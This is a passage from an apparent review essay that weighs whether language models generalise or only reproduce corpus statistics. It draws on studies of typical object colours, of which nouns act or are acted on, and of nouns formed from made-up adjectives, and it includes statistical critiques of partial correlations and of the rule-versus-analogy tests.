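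With "some", "few" and "no", the share of answers that matched the typical colour fell to 27.3%, 22.5% and 14.0%. It should fall with "few" and "no", since it is false that no bananas are yellow. If GPT-3 had only stored a link between *banana* and *yellow*, it would have given the same answer whatever the quantifier. It must have combined the noun with the quantifier across hundreds of objects, which is hard to explain as recall of stored strings.

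### Whether the text states the colours elsewhere

The n-gram counts cover only phrases of two or three words in which the colour comes before the object. They miss sentences such as "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen" and any longer passage that states the colour. Larger models may just be better at remembering such passages. Liu and colleagues concede that what looks like generalisation would then only be memory of a context similar to the prompt. They had no counts over longer stretches of text and left this to future work.

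The web contains explicit statements of typical colours. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) took single colours for 708 objects from the colour field of Wikidata, a public database. A model wouldn't need such a statement for every object. If the corpus gave the colour of tangerines, a model could extend it to clementines, which occur in similar sentences. The colour results don't rule out this kind of generalisation by analogy.

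A further problem is that Google Books was not the training corpus of any of these models. Liu and colleagues reply that the difference is unlikely to be large enough to lift accuracy on single-colour objects to 80%. This is plausible, but their own figures show that two corpora can differ considerably. Counts from Wikipedia correlate with those from Google Books at only 66.5, and the most frequent colour matches the annotators' top colour for 23.3% of the objects in Wikipedia, compared with 36.3% in Google Books. A model that copied Wikipedia's counts perfectly would match Google Books about as well as PaLM-540B does without examples. PaLM's correlation of 60.1 with examples therefore does not prove that it departed from the statistics of its own corpus.

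The models are less likely to have seen the test answers. The training data of the largest GPT-3 model ended in June 2021, and CoDa appeared that October. PaLM's cut-off is unknown, but PaLM did only slightly better than GPT-3.

The best way to settle the matter would be to count how often objects and colours occur together in the real training text, which is now possible for models with public corpora. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two terms of a fact occurred in the same training sequence of OLMo, an open model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) built n-gram and co-occurrence tables from the corpus of OLMo's successor, OLMo2. The same could be done with *banana* and *yellow*. If the typical colour turned out to be the most frequent one within whole sequences, the success of large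 models would be much weaker evidence of abstraction.

The results refute the claim that models cannot learn typical colours from text alone. This holds even if PaLM recalled every colour from a sentence in its corpus, because it would still have learned the colours from text.

### Colour and reporting bias in newer models

Later models do well on CoDa without worked examples. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, tested Qwen2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters. Their log-probabilities correlated with the annotators' judgements at 50.3 and 51.3, compared with 34.7 for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM without examples. Asking the models to rank the colours instead raised the correlation to 57.4 for Qwen2 and lowered it to 46.6 for Mistral. Both models had also been trained to follow instructions, so pre-training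 may not fully explain these results.

GPT-4 picked the more typical of two colours in 94.6% of cases. But it overrated black as a colour for sheep, presumably because of the idiom "black sheep", so a frequent phrase can distort the answers of even a mostly accurate model. Cui and colleagues compared the models only with annotators. Their results therefore show that the models identify typical colours more accurately, but not whether they follow the corpus less.

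A finer test used shades with no everyday name. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 70 concepts with each of 71 colours. They gave the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used in web pages, such as #FFFFFF for white. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 on average, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten answers, against an agreement ceiling of 0.93. GPT-4 did worst on concepts such as *leisure*, for which people have no strong colour in mind and agree less with each other.

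Few of the 4,970 pairs of a word and a code can be common phrases, so the model is unlikely to have learned them from simple counts of neighbouring words. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it learned from a less direct pattern, because web pages contain colour codes alongside text about what they show. This pattern is still a statistic of the corpus, but it links many words and codes at once.

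Training on images seems to help, though not in every test. In the study by Cui and colleagues, a version of CLIP had the best score on CoDa, 62.9. Mukherjee and colleagues found average correlations of 0.39 for a small text-only Qwen model and 0.50 for its counterpart with vision. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models with vision averaged only 2.3 percentage points more than the text-only models they were built from. But their questions also covered shapes, sounds, touch, taste and smell, so the gain on colour alone could be larger.

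Some researchers now worry about the opposite problem, that models are too strongly biased towards typical colours. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tests this with pictures of objects in unlikely colours, and *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) runs a similar test with partly coloured line drawings.

Success on colour may not extend to other things that people leave unsaid. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) set colour aside as an easy case for models that learn from captioned images. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned images. Black shoes are also about the same colour as a black horse, so a model can learn *black* from one object and apply it to another. The researchers estimate that spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, appear in only 0.1% of the captions. On questions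 about space, time, counting and negation, open models scored an average of 54 points below people, and the researchers found that larger models and more data were unlikely to close the gap. Captions written to specific instructions did help, which supports their view that the gap was caused by information missing from ordinary captions.

The evidence from text is mixed. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models to rate how striking general statements such as "Tigers are striped" were. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated most statements as mildly striking, however common the property was. Larger models and reasoning models rated common properties as clearly unremarkable, so they distinguished common properties from those worth mentioning.

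Everyday events were harder for the models. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) asked people and ten models questions such as how likely it is that someone who thanks their boss means it. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 on both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51).

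The scoring may make the models look worse than they are. Chi and colleagues reduced the ratings to "likely" or "unlikely", so a model that ranked the events in the same order as people could still put the cutoff in a different place. The human ratings were also noisy, with only three raters for each question. Still, the gap from the 94.6% on pairs of colours is large. One likely reason is that a corpus contains many more kinds of evidence that bananas are yellow than that people usually mean it when they say thank you.

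## Which nouns act and which are acted on

"This author writes easily" and "This passage writes easily" have the same structure, but the author does the writing, while the passage is what somebody writes. Linguists call the author the agent, because it performs the action, and the passage the patient, because it undergoes the action. The grammar doesn't show which is which, so a reader has to know that authors usually write things and that passages don't.

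Nouns therefore have typical roles, much as objects have typical colours, and researchers can measure these roles by asking annotators or by counting how often each noun fills each role in a corpus. Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) did both in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*. One model they tested matched the annotators far better than the corpus counts did, and nearly as well as the annotators matched each other. On the face of it, this is much stronger evidence of abstraction than the colour results.

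### The ratings, the counts and the three experiments

The researchers listed 23 verbs, such as *sell*, *bake* and *photograph*, that can take either an agent or a patient as their subject when they have no object. They then chose nouns to go with each verb, 233 in all. Nineteen annotators saw each noun by itself and rated how likely it was to be an agent, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). When the researchers split the annotators randomly into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.968. This sets a very high ceiling for agreement, probably because most of the nouns are easy to rate. The agents are nearly all people, such as *chef* and *pianist*, and the patients are nearly all things, such as *pizza* and *flute*.

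The main corpus measure came from Google Syntactic Ngrams, a collection of phrase counts from English books with the grammatical relations marked:

subject ratio = count as subject / (count as subject + count as direct object)

This ratio correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.762. The second measure used Propbank, a much smaller collection of text in which agents and patients are labelled, so the researchers could count them directly. Only 166 of the nouns occurred there in either role, and the correlation with the ratings was 0.555.

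The team tested 14 models from the BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. In the first experiment, the prompt gave four labelled examples (*John* and *nurse* as agents, *vase* and *mango* as patients) followed by a test noun. The score was the log-probability of "agent" as the next word minus that of "patient". Because the order of examples can affect a model's answers, the team ran everything twice, moving the first example to the end in the second run, and averaged the results.

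The task in the second experiment was to identify the noun's role in 820 ambiguous sentences like the two about writing. The third experiment added an object, so that the noun's position determined its role, regardless of the role it usually has. For example, the paper must be the agent in "This paper writes something easily", and the author must be the patient in "Something writes this author easily".

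### One model far ahead of the rest

In the first experiment, GPT-3 text-davinci-003 (davinci-003) correlated with the annotators at 0.939 but with the subject ratio at only 0.730. The best of the other 13 models was the smallest version of GPT-2, at 0.650. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers in the third experiment.

| Model | Noun alone: annotators | Noun alone: n-grams | Ambiguous sentence: annotators | Noun as subject | Noun as object |
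|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1b | 0.016 | −0.129 | 0.161 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.650 | 0.569 | 0.424 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.358 | 0.349 | 0.507 | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-3 ada-001 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.496 | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | 0.467 | 0.461 | 0.647 | 98% | 42% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 0.939 | 0.730 | 0.919 | 99% | 99% |

Many of the low scores are weak evidence of what the models had learned about nouns, because a model that can't do the task as posed may still have learned which nouns tend to act. In the third experiment, with one order of examples, BLOOM 7.1b labelled 97% of the subjects correctly but only 9% of the objects. With the other order, it labelled 2% of the subjects and all of the objects correctly. It was giving nearly every sentence the same label, and the order of the examples determined which one.

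In the ambiguous sentences, davinci-003 gave the right label about 91% of the time. A model that always answered "patient" would have scored 58%, and more than half of the models did no better. Davinci-003 made 78 errors with one order of examples and 70 with the other, and all but one of these errors labelled a patient as an agent. Nearly half involved vehicles, as in "This jet flies smoothly", where the jet arguably does the flying. Other answers are harder to defend. Given the noun alone, davinci-003 favoured "agent" more strongly for *truck* than for any other noun on the patient list, while the annotators put trucks almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

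The third experiment rules out the possibility that Davinci-003 relied only on how often each noun acts, because it would then have given *author* the same label in both positions and got one wrong. A rule that subjects are always agents would label every sentence in that experiment correctly, but would score only 42% on the ambiguous sentences. Davinci-003 did well on both, so it must have used the noun itself in the ambiguous sentences and the noun's position in the third experiment.

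However, the prompt made the third experiment easier than it looks. Its four examples included a nurse as a patient and a hammer as an agent, so they showed that position mattered more than the noun. Every sentence with the noun as object also began with "Something", so a model could have learned from the examples to label those sentences "patient" without working out who did what. Davinci-001 was given the same examples and got most of these sentences wrong, so at least one model did not reliably use this shortcut.

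### How a noisy count can make copying look like abstraction

The first experiment provides the three correlations needed for a partial correlation: 0.939 between model and annotators, 0.730 between model and corpus, and 0.762 between annotators and corpus. Holding the n-gram measure constant leaves a correlation between model and annotators of:

(0.939 − 0.730 × 0.762) / √((1 − 0.730²) × (1 − 0.762²)) = 0.383 / 0.443 ≈ 0.86

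If we control for the annotators instead, the correlation between Davinci-003's output and the corpus is only 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 232 nouns. Davinci-003's output seems to match the annotators rather than the corpus wherever the two disagree. PaLM's colour rankings, however, still correlated with the corpus counts after the same adjustment.

That conclusion depends on how well the n-gram measure captures the text. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths to explain the problem. Both go up on hot days, and in one simulated summer they correlated at 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature constant removed the correlation, as it should. Holding people's rough ratings of the heat constant left a correlation of 0.33, which could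 be mistaken for a direct link between ice cream and drowning. A larger sample would only make this spurious link look more certain.

The subject ratio may be a rough rating of the same kind. Suppose that some unmeasured quantity F, such as how often each noun acts across all the text davinci-003 was trained on, lies behind all three measures. Suppose also that each measure reflects F plus some noise of its own. The correlation of a measure with F is called its loading, and the correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.95 for the model, 0.99 for the annotators and 0.77 for the n-gram measure give:

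- model and annotators: 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94
- model and corpus: 0.95 × 0.77 ≈ 0.73
- annotators and corpus: 0.99 × 0.77 ≈ 0.76

These are the three correlations that Tjuatja and colleagues found. In this scenario the model and the annotators share only F, so their partial correlation would be zero if F itself could be held constant. It is 0.86 only because a poor substitute for F is held constant instead.

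The algebra shows why. With loadings a for the model, b for the annotators and c for the corpus, the top of the partial correlation formula becomes:

ab − (ac × bc) = ab × (1 − c²)

This is zero only if the corpus measure is perfect (c = 1). In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a paper on statistics for nutrition research, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) prove that the spurious partial correlation keeps growing as the control variable gets noisier, if the other two measures stay the same.

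Three correlations are too few to settle whether this account is right, because one can usually choose its three loadings to fit them exactly, which leaves no data that could show it to be wrong. A good fit also doesn't show what F is. F might be a statistic of the training text that davinci-003 has captured more accurately than Google's counts do. It might equally be a general notion of what can act, which the model and the annotators share and which books reflect imperfectly. The first would be distributional memorisation and the second abstraction, but both produce the same three correlations.

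### How noisy the count would have to be

The subject ratio is noisy because a subject isn't always an agent. In "The window broke", the window is the patient. The counts also mix the senses of a word, whereas the annotators were told that *turkey* meant the meat and *model* meant a person. Propbank avoids the first problem but has too little text. It matched the annotators better than the subject ratio did only once Tjuatja and colleagues kept just the nouns that occurred at least 27 times in one of the two roles, which left only 33 nouns.

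They explain the main result by suggesting that such corpora may be too small, or too limited in genre, to capture human judgements fully, and that models trained on much more text do better. This may well be right, but it isn't evidence of abstraction, because a model that had only recorded text statistics would also do better with more text.

The objection does need the proxy to be quite bad. Assume that only part of the variation in the subject ratio reflects the real statistic in the training text, and that the rest is noise unrelated to the model or the annotators. The partial correlation between model and annotators, with the real statistic held constant, would then be:

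| Share of the subject ratio that reflects the real statistic | Model and annotators, real statistic held constant |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.72 |
| 65% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 59% | about 0 |

If the subject ratio were 70% accurate in this sense, most of the apparent evidence would remain. It would disappear only at around 60%. Nobody has measured the true figure, but 60% is plausible. The colour counts from Wikipedia and Google Books correlated at 0.665, even though they were the same kind of count. The subject ratio comes from a different corpus and also counts subjects, which differ slightly from agents.

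The annotators' loading of 0.99 is a better reply to the objection. Judging by how well the two groups of annotators agreed, the average of all 19 could hardly correlate with anything above 0.99. So if F were a text statistic, it would have to predict people's ratings about as well as anything could. That seems too much to expect of a plain count, given the reporting bias in text.

F could instead be something simpler than agency, such as whether a noun refers to a person. This would predict the ratings well, because the test nouns divide neatly into people and things. A corpus contains many clues to which nouns refer to people. These nouns are replaced by *he* or *she*, they take *who* rather than *which*, and many end in *-er* or *-ist*. A model that sorted nouns by these clues would be generalising, but it could do so without representing who acts on whom.

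Better test items would include nouns like "hostage", a person who is usually acted on, and "storm", a thing that usually acts. If a model agreed with annotators on many such nouns, the distinction between people and things couldn't explain the agreement. Calculating the correlation separately for people and for things would also be a harder test than calculating it across both.

A further corpus measure could help test whether there is a single F. With the loadings above, Propbank's loading is about 0.6, so if there is a single F, the two corpus measures should correlate at about 0.45. A much higher correlation would mean that they share something about text that the annotators and davinci-003 don't. This would be some evidence that the model had not just absorbed the statistics of its corpus, unless what they shared was peculiar to those two collections. As with colour, counts from a model's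 real training text would be better.

### Whether human feedback explains the match

OpenAI had also trained Davinci-003 after pre-training to follow instructions, and had adjusted it using people's judgements of its answers. Its close match with annotators might therefore come partly from those judgements rather than from the corpus.

The jump from davinci-001's score of 0.467 to davinci-003's 0.939 could come from a different base model, from reinforcement learning, or from both. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI made the two models. Davinci-001 started from the original GPT-3. OpenAI then trained it on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that human raters had given the top score, so it had already had a form of human feedback. Davinci-003 descended from code-davinci-002, whose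 training data also included billions of lines of computer code. It then had reinforcement learning, guided by a reward model that OpenAI had trained on people's comparisons of answers.

Text-davinci-002 would have been a more useful comparison, because it came from the same base as davinci-003 but without the reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues found that the two models performed similarly on most of the other language tasks they tested. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning alone produced the jump, but none of those tasks involved judging single nouns. Davinci-003 itself can no longer be tested, because OpenAI retired it in January 2024 and had not released its weights, according to LLM Reference's *text-davinci*.

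Tjuatja and colleagues collected the ratings for the study, so direct copying isn't a concern. The later training more likely helped the model interpret the question. "Agent" and "patient" are technical terms here, but both have much more common everyday meanings. A model using only those meanings might reasonably connect *nurse* with *patient*.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, provide good evidence that understanding the question is separate from knowing which sentence is more plausible. They tested three open models with 7 billion parameters, each in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned version, on pairs of sentences with the roles swapped, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences, and also asked the models directly which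 was more plausible.

For pairs in which both participants are people or animals, tuning reduced the share in which Mistral gave the more plausible sentence the higher log-probability from 82% to 73%, but raised its accuracy when asked to choose a sentence from 63% to 84%. The other two models stayed at chance on every question, tuned or not, although their log-probabilities favoured the plausible sentence in more than 70% of the pairs.

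The pre-trained versions had thus already learned much about who does what to whom. They did even better when one participant was a thing, preferring "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93% to 97% of such pairs. Tuning mainly changed whether Mistral could give this information when asked. If the same is true of davinci-003, its pre-training supplied most of what it knew about nouns, and its later training helped it use the labels. But this is a guess, because Kauf and colleagues tested far smaller models.

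### Tests on open models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 233-noun test on an open model of 2025 or 2026. The closest test measures how well a noun suits a role with a particular verb, for instance whether *pizza* is more likely to eat or to be eaten. In *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2024) compared models' answers with 1,444 ratings of this fit that psychologists published in 1998. With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations were 0.66 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.64 for GPT-4.1, 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.27 for Llama 3.2. Older systems, trained on text with labelled roles, reached 0.44 at most.

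People agree less on this task than on single nouns. The researchers put the upper limit for their test sets between the mid-0.60s and the mid-0.70s, so GPT-4 Turbo was already close to it. The gap between open and closed models is hard to interpret because the two open models were small, with 3 billion and 7.6 billion parameters. The researchers also scored only the models' written answers and left log-probabilities to future work. The results of Kauf and colleagues suggest that scoring written answers would underestimate small models in particular.

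Small open models can match people closely when the test uses sentence probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a probability-based score from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 correlated at 0.79 with people's judgements of how acceptable 80 verbs were in certain sentence patterns. Although this test didn't cover which nouns act, it suggests that the similarly sized BLOOM model's result of 0.016 had more to do with the labelling task than with the model's size.

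In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined whether four models internally represent agents (who acts) and patients (who is acted on). People judge two sentences to be similar when the same participant acts in both. The models' representations of whole sentences were similar mainly when the grammar was similar, regardless of who was acting. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked agents and patients independently of the grammar. The models therefore encode who acts on whom, but this information affects their sentence representations less than it affects people's judgements.

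## Turning made-up adjectives into nouns

In the tests on colours and on agents, researchers had to count words in a substitute for the training text, and they tested nouns that a model could have seen thousands of times. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, avoided both problems. They generated 200 made-up adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and tested which noun GPT-J would form from each. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters, and anyone can search its training corpus, the Pile, so they could confirm that neither the adjectives nor the nouns GPT-J might form from them occurred there.

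GPT-J had no stored noun to reproduce, so it had to generalise, either by rule or by analogy with words it had seen. McCoy and colleagues couldn't determine which of these GPT-2 used to form new plurals. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses analogy and that rules play no part. They have some evidence for analogy, but their case against rules is weaker than they suggest.

### Why regular endings can't decide

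English turns adjectives into nouns mostly by adding *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness*, so the made-up adjective *friquish* would become *friquishness* either by a rule or by analogy with *selfish*. In the same way, a made-up verb that rhymed with *walk* would take *-ed* by either route.

Researchers still sometimes treat success on new words as a sign that a model applies rules. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) tested how well models form Arabic words by fitting a root into a pattern. GPT-4 did well on both real and made-up words, and the paper takes this to suggest that it applies rules instead of relying on memorised words. The result is evidence against verbatim memorisation, but a model that copied the pattern of the most similar real word would also have done well.

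A model that only stores examples can produce exactly the same output as a rule. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that a model which only compares new items with stored ones, giving some features more weight than others, can reproduce many results in visual classification that psychologists had attributed to rules. If a model compared adjectives only by their last three letters, every word in *-ish* would be equally similar to *selfish*, so the model would behave as if it had a rule.

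Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* are more useful because some form nouns with *-ity* (*sensitive*, *sensitivity*) and others with *-ness* (*attractive*, *attractiveness*). A broad rule may favour one ending for a new word while the real words most like it usually take the other.

It also matters how one counts the real words. A count of types includes each noun once, however common it is, and a count of tokens includes every occurrence. The preprint that Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title gives the number of nouns of each kind in the Pile and their average frequency, from which both shares follow:

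| Adjective ends in | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Share of *-ity* by types | Share of *-ity* by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | 91% | 98% |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | 0% | 0% |
| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65% | 90% |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | 36% | 56% |

For *-ous*, the two counts disagree about which ending is more common, because a small number of very frequent nouns end in *-ity*.

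### One model with rules and one with examples

To get exact predictions from each theory, Hofmann and colleagues used two cognitive models, programs designed to simulate how people form words. They fitted each model twice to the adjective–noun pairs in the Pile for the four endings, once counting types and once counting tokens.

The first is the Minimal Generalization Learner, which works by rule. Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, explain it with English verbs:

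1. The program writes a separate rule for each pair of words. From *miss* and *missed*, which ends in a *t* sound, it gets "add *t* after *miss*". From *press* it gets "add *t* after *press*".
2. It merges rules that make the same change and keeps whatever their contexts share. These two become "add *t* after an *s* that follows a vowel like those in *miss* and *press*". Repeated merging produces rules of every width, from a few similar words to all verbs.
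3. It calculates each rule's reliability, which is the number of words the rule gets right (its hits) divided by the number it could apply to (its scope).
4. It lowers the score of rules with a small scope, because 5 correct out of 5 is weaker evidence than 990 out of 1,000.
5. For a new word, it uses the applicable rule with the highest adjusted score.

The adjustment in the fourth step uses two formulas:

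p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z × √(p* × (1 − p*) / scope)

The constant z sets the size of the penalty. With the program's default of about 1.15, the rule that is right 5 times out of 5 gets a confidence of 0.77, and the one that is right 990 times out of 1,000 gets 0.99. The program is a strong competitor to analogy because it can have several rules for the same ending, such as one for all adjectives in *-ive* and narrower ones for those in *-tive* or *-lative*.

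The second program, the Generalized Context Model, works by analogy. It has no rules. It stores all the pairs and compares a new adjective with every one of them. Its support for *-ness* is a sum over the stored adjectives that take *-ness*:

support for *-ness* = Σ nⱼ × exp(−(dⱼ / s)^p)

Here dⱼ is the difference in sound between the new adjective and stored adjective j. The weight nⱼ is 1 if the program counts types, and the frequency of the noun if the program counts tokens. The program calculates the support for *-ity* in the same way and chooses the ending with more support.

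The constants s and p control how quickly a stored word loses influence as it becomes less similar. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues set s to 0.3 and p to 1 in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*. A word at a distance of 0.1 then adds 0.72 to the sum and one at 0.6 adds 0.14, so one word at the shorter distance outweighs five at the longer distance.

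Studies disagree about which program better explains how people form words. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, found that rules better predicted people's ratings of made-up verbs, and that their analogical model favoured implausible forms based on a single similar verb. Rácz and colleagues later tested 316 made-up verbs and found that the analogical model better predicted people's choices, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.39 for the rule model, though the rules still added some predictive power.

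### What GPT-J did with the new words

The adjective *pepulative* shows how the predictions can differ. In the rule model, the most reliable rule that applies adds *-ity* to adjectives ending in *-tive*, which gives *pepulativity* for both types and tokens.

The analogical model's answer depends on whether it counts types or tokens. In the Pile, 88 nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative* end in *-ity* and 27 end in *-ness*. When the model counts types, it follows the larger group and chooses *pepulativity*. When it counts tokens, the frequency of the closest words matters much more. *Manipulative* is very similar to *pepulative*, and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. If the distance between the two adjectives were 0.2, *manipulative* would add about 0.5 to each side in the type-based model, which would make no difference, but 793 to *-ness*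 and 13 to *-ity* in the token-based model. With several close neighbours like this, the token-based model chooses *pepulativeness*, as GPT-J did.

For the full test, Hofmann and colleagues compared the log-probabilities GPT-J gave to the two nouns. They used 12 prompts, ranging from just "Noun:" to an explicit instruction to turn the adjective into a noun, and averaged the results. The table shows how often each cognitive model chose the same ending as GPT-J, with 50 adjectives in each row.

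| Adjective ends in | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings don't distinguish between the models, as expected. Every version always chose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so the first two rows only show how often GPT-J did the same.

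The token-based analogical model matched GPT-J best on both variable endings. For *-ous*, it did significantly better than the other three models. For *-ive*, it did not do significantly better than the token-based rule model, so for half of the informative words the results don't show which of the two explains GPT-J better.

Even the significant lead, on *-ous*, is only 4.6 percentage points over the best rule model, or just over two words in 50. When both programs counted types, the rule model matched GPT-J slightly better on both endings. The result therefore favours one combination of analogy and token counts rather than analogy in general.

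None of the programs fits GPT-J closely, either. The two kinds of cognitive model agreed with each other on only 54% of the *-ive* and *-ous* adjectives, so one could have fit GPT-J much better than the other. GPT-J differed from the token-based analogical model on about three words in ten, so it doesn't work exactly like that model.

Some of the made-up adjectives, such as *suspibious*, *submistive* and *glamalous*, also look like misspellings, since each is a letter or two away from a common word. GPT-J learned from a lot of web text, where typing errors are frequent, so it may have treated *suspibious* as *suspicious* and used the ending it had stored for that word. This would still be a kind of analogy, but a much narrower kind than combining evidence from many similar words.

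### Why frequency effects don't exclude a rule

GPT-J might use analogy for the variable endings and rules for the regular ones, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for English verbs. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues used real words, taking all 48,995 adjectives in the Pile that had one of ten endings and a noun in *-ity* or *-ness*. On average, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile for 89.5% of them. The researchers see this as a sign that GPT-J has stored many individual nouns.

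That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the counts in the preprint imply that a list of ten rules, one for each ending, would agree with the Pile on between 86% and 93% of the adjectives. The variable endings provide better evidence. GPT-J agreed with the Pile on 84.2% of adjectives in *-ive* and 78.8% of those in *-ous*. The ending alone is a poor guide for these adjectives, so GPT-J must have had information about smaller groups of words or about individual words.

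The researchers then looked for an effect of frequency within each ending. They selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and defined GPT-J's confidence as:

confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not)

They compared nouns that occur up to 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. They argue that if a rule produces all the nouns in *-ishness*, GPT-J's confidence should be the same for both groups, because a rule ignores how often individual words occur. Confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with every ending and every prompt. They conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the endings.

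This conclusion doesn't follow. The test excludes a theory in which speakers store *rotate* but never *rotated*, because a rule can always supply the regular form. A language model was never likely to fit that theory. Each time *selfishness* occurs in the corpus, training makes it slightly more probable, whatever else the model has learned. A model could have both a rule and a memory of particular nouns:

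confidence = R + M(f)

R is the rule's contribution for every adjective with a given ending. M(f) is memory's contribution, which grows with the noun's frequency f. For a made-up adjective M is zero, so the output depends only on the rule. Such a model would produce every new word in *-ishness* by rule and still show a frequency effect on the familiar ones. Hofmann and colleagues say in their introduction that models might memorise examples but generalise only by rule. A test on words in the training text can't exclude this possibility.

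The prompts add to the problem because four of the 12, including "Noun:", don't contain the adjective. With these prompts, the test measures only the probability GPT-J assigns to the noun, so frequent nouns would score higher even if the model had a perfect rule.

The researchers also report that frequency mattered more where the two endings compete. They measured this by entropy, which is zero when every adjective in a class takes the same ending and highest when the split is even. Entropy explained 75% of the variation in the size of the frequency effect. They call this pattern completely at odds with rules and consistent with analogy, which predicts that GPT-J will rely more on its memory of a word when similar adjectives take different endings.

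Part of the pattern may come from how they measured it. They express the increase relative to GPT-J's confidence about rare nouns, which is much higher for the regular endings. Suppose that this confidence is 10 for *-ish* and 4 for *-ive*, and that high frequency adds 2 to both. The relative increase would be 20% for *-ish* and 50% for *-ive*, although memory contributed equally to both. A rule model that stored frequent nouns would therefore also show the pattern if its rules differed in confidence, as Albright and Hayes's do.

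Two of GPT-J's choices count against a strict rule. With one of the prompts, it preferred *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, although the Pile has no noun in *-ishity*. According to the preprint, GPT-J may have been influenced by the earlier part of the word, which should be irrelevant. But these were two choices out of 600, and a rule that is occasionally overridden would also produce them.

### Patterns that coexist with stored examples

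Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the study. The most relevant criticism of the choice it offers comes from Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. Leonie Weissweiler also co-wrote the GPT-J study. The three argue that natural language depends on constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. A construction can be a single word, a fixed phrase or a pattern with open slots, such as "X is the new Y". Unlike a rule, it is sensitive to frequency and similarity, and its slots don't accept everything. "Orange is the new oil" doesn't make sense, although it fills the slots with nouns just as "Orange is the new black" does.

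They also say that productive patterns normally exist alongside familiar examples. People can invent new sentences with "X is the new Y" and also remember "50 is the new 40". If that is right, we should expect stored nouns in *-ishness* alongside a general pattern for *-ish*, so they are not evidence against the pattern.

Weissweiler and colleagues' account probably describes English better than a strict division between rules and analogies does, but it is harder to test. They allow for constructions that behave like rules as a limiting case, so almost any result with *-ity* and *-ness* would be compatible with their view. They don't specify how much of GPT-J's behaviour with a new word should come from the general pattern and how much from similar words.

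Analogy doesn't seem to be enough for every task. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examined questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. People might answer by thinking of a counterfeit purse or a fake watch, or they might combine the meanings of the two words. The researchers built a program that used only analogies. It reproduced many but not all of people's answers, and on new pairs of words it did worse than the best language model from an earlier study. The researchers think this suggests that the language model wasn't only using analogy.

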